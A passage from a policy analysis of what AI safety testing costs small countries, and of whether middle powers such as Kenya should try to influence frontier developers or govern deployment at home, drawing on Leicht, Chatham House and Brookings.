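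Language tests are cheap because each answer is short, but long cyber tests are expensive. The British and American institutes allowed Kimi K3 100 million tokens per attempt, which could cost US$1,000 at the same price of US$10 per million tokens. Ten attempts on each of 20 models would cost US$200,000, not counting the cost of building a simulated network. A small country would do better to borrow the institutes' results than to run these tests itself.

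If five countries shared the server and its secure network, each would save about US$288,000 a year, or 21 percent of the cheaper budget before contingency. Sharing specialists could save more, since few countries need a full-time expert in biological weapons.

A government that cannot afford US$1.6 million could start with the incident desk and three testers, without its own server. This would cost about US$520,000 a year on the same assumptions, with local pay and the full set of language tests. Three testers could check a health ministry's chatbot before it went into use, but the unit would struggle if two of them left for better-paid jobs.

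### Whether such countries can influence frontier developers

Analysts disagree about whether countries without a frontier developer should use their resources to influence how companies build models or concentrate on how people use them at home. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that "middle powers", countries with some economic weight but no frontier developer, should concentrate on use at home.

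Leicht thinks the EU could not keep enforcing its AI Act against a frontier developer once the rules became a real burden, because the company would ask the US government for help. Europe's privacy law spread partly because officials worked out the details before many politicians were paying attention, and AI now gets far too much attention for that to happen again. Leicht adds that trying to control American companies from abroad makes safety policy look foreign in the United States. It also makes its supporters less credible with their own governments, which want advice that serves the national interest.

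Leicht thinks countries should instead prepare for the models that will arrive anyway. They could pay for better defences against AI-assisted crime and attacks, and plan for a future in which money that once paid local workers goes to American AI companies, which their governments would struggle to tax. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the economic case that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

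That plan requires access to the models. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht suggested that a country could host data centres for a frontier developer in return for a promise that its market would get the same models as the American one. Such a promise would not have kept Fable 5 available in June 2026, because Americans lost it too. Leicht also estimated that a group of allies could build its own frontier model for about US$500 billion over four years, but doubted that any treasury would pay its share.

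Access deals of this kind suit rich countries. Leicht's example is a one-gigawatt data centre built within one or two years, and Kenya's peak electricity demand is only a little over two gigawatts. Oladimeji objected in a forum comment that Leicht's argument assumes working institutions, technical capacity and enough economic weight for frontier developers to notice. Nigeria has a strong financial technology industry but almost no presence where people make decisions about AI governance. Galdon Clavell and Magaard complain that safety institutes neglect systems already in use in the Global South. Their complaint supports a focus on deployment, but it also suggests that poor countries need some say in what the institutes study.

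Others think countries can gain influence by acting together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger together. Another Chatham House paper, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, offers sharing sovereignty as one of four strategies. The others are specialising in part of the AI supply chain, aligning with a superpower, and using AI from several countries to spread the risk. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that governments make binding agreements to buy from one another's AI companies, which would give those companies dependable customers.

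The evidence so far supports Leicht on frontier development. Britain has one of the most experienced testing bodies in the world, yet OpenAI and Anthropic could reportedly withhold new models from it. Brazil made Meta change how it used personal data, and Canadian regulators got OpenAI to filter its training data, so a country can use access to its market to influence some of what developers do. Neither case shows that a country can stop a company from training a model with dangerous abilities. Schwab and colleagues found that most of what the twenty jurisdictions they studied have written already concerns deployment, so these governments have largely made the change Leicht recommends.

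Leicht's approach leaves the models themselves as dangerous as before. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can break into hospital networks, Kenya can improve its hospitals' security but cannot recall the model. Shared testing would give Kenya an earlier and more reliable warning but no power over the developer.

For a small country, the two strategies require much of the same spending. Kenya needs Kiswahili tests and an incident desk to govern deployment, and it could also contribute both to a group of countries. Public purchasing is another way to combine the strategies. Schwab and colleagues report that Leicht distinguishes between asking every supplier for the same evidence and favouring domestic suppliers, which Leicht sees as a step towards harmful protectionism. The members of the East African Community could agree to ask every AI supplier for the same Kiswahili safety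 results before a ministry buys its product. The tests would be cheap to run, so a developer would have little reason to refuse. If the countries demanded that it retrain the model, the cost would be far higher, and the East African market might be too small to justify it.
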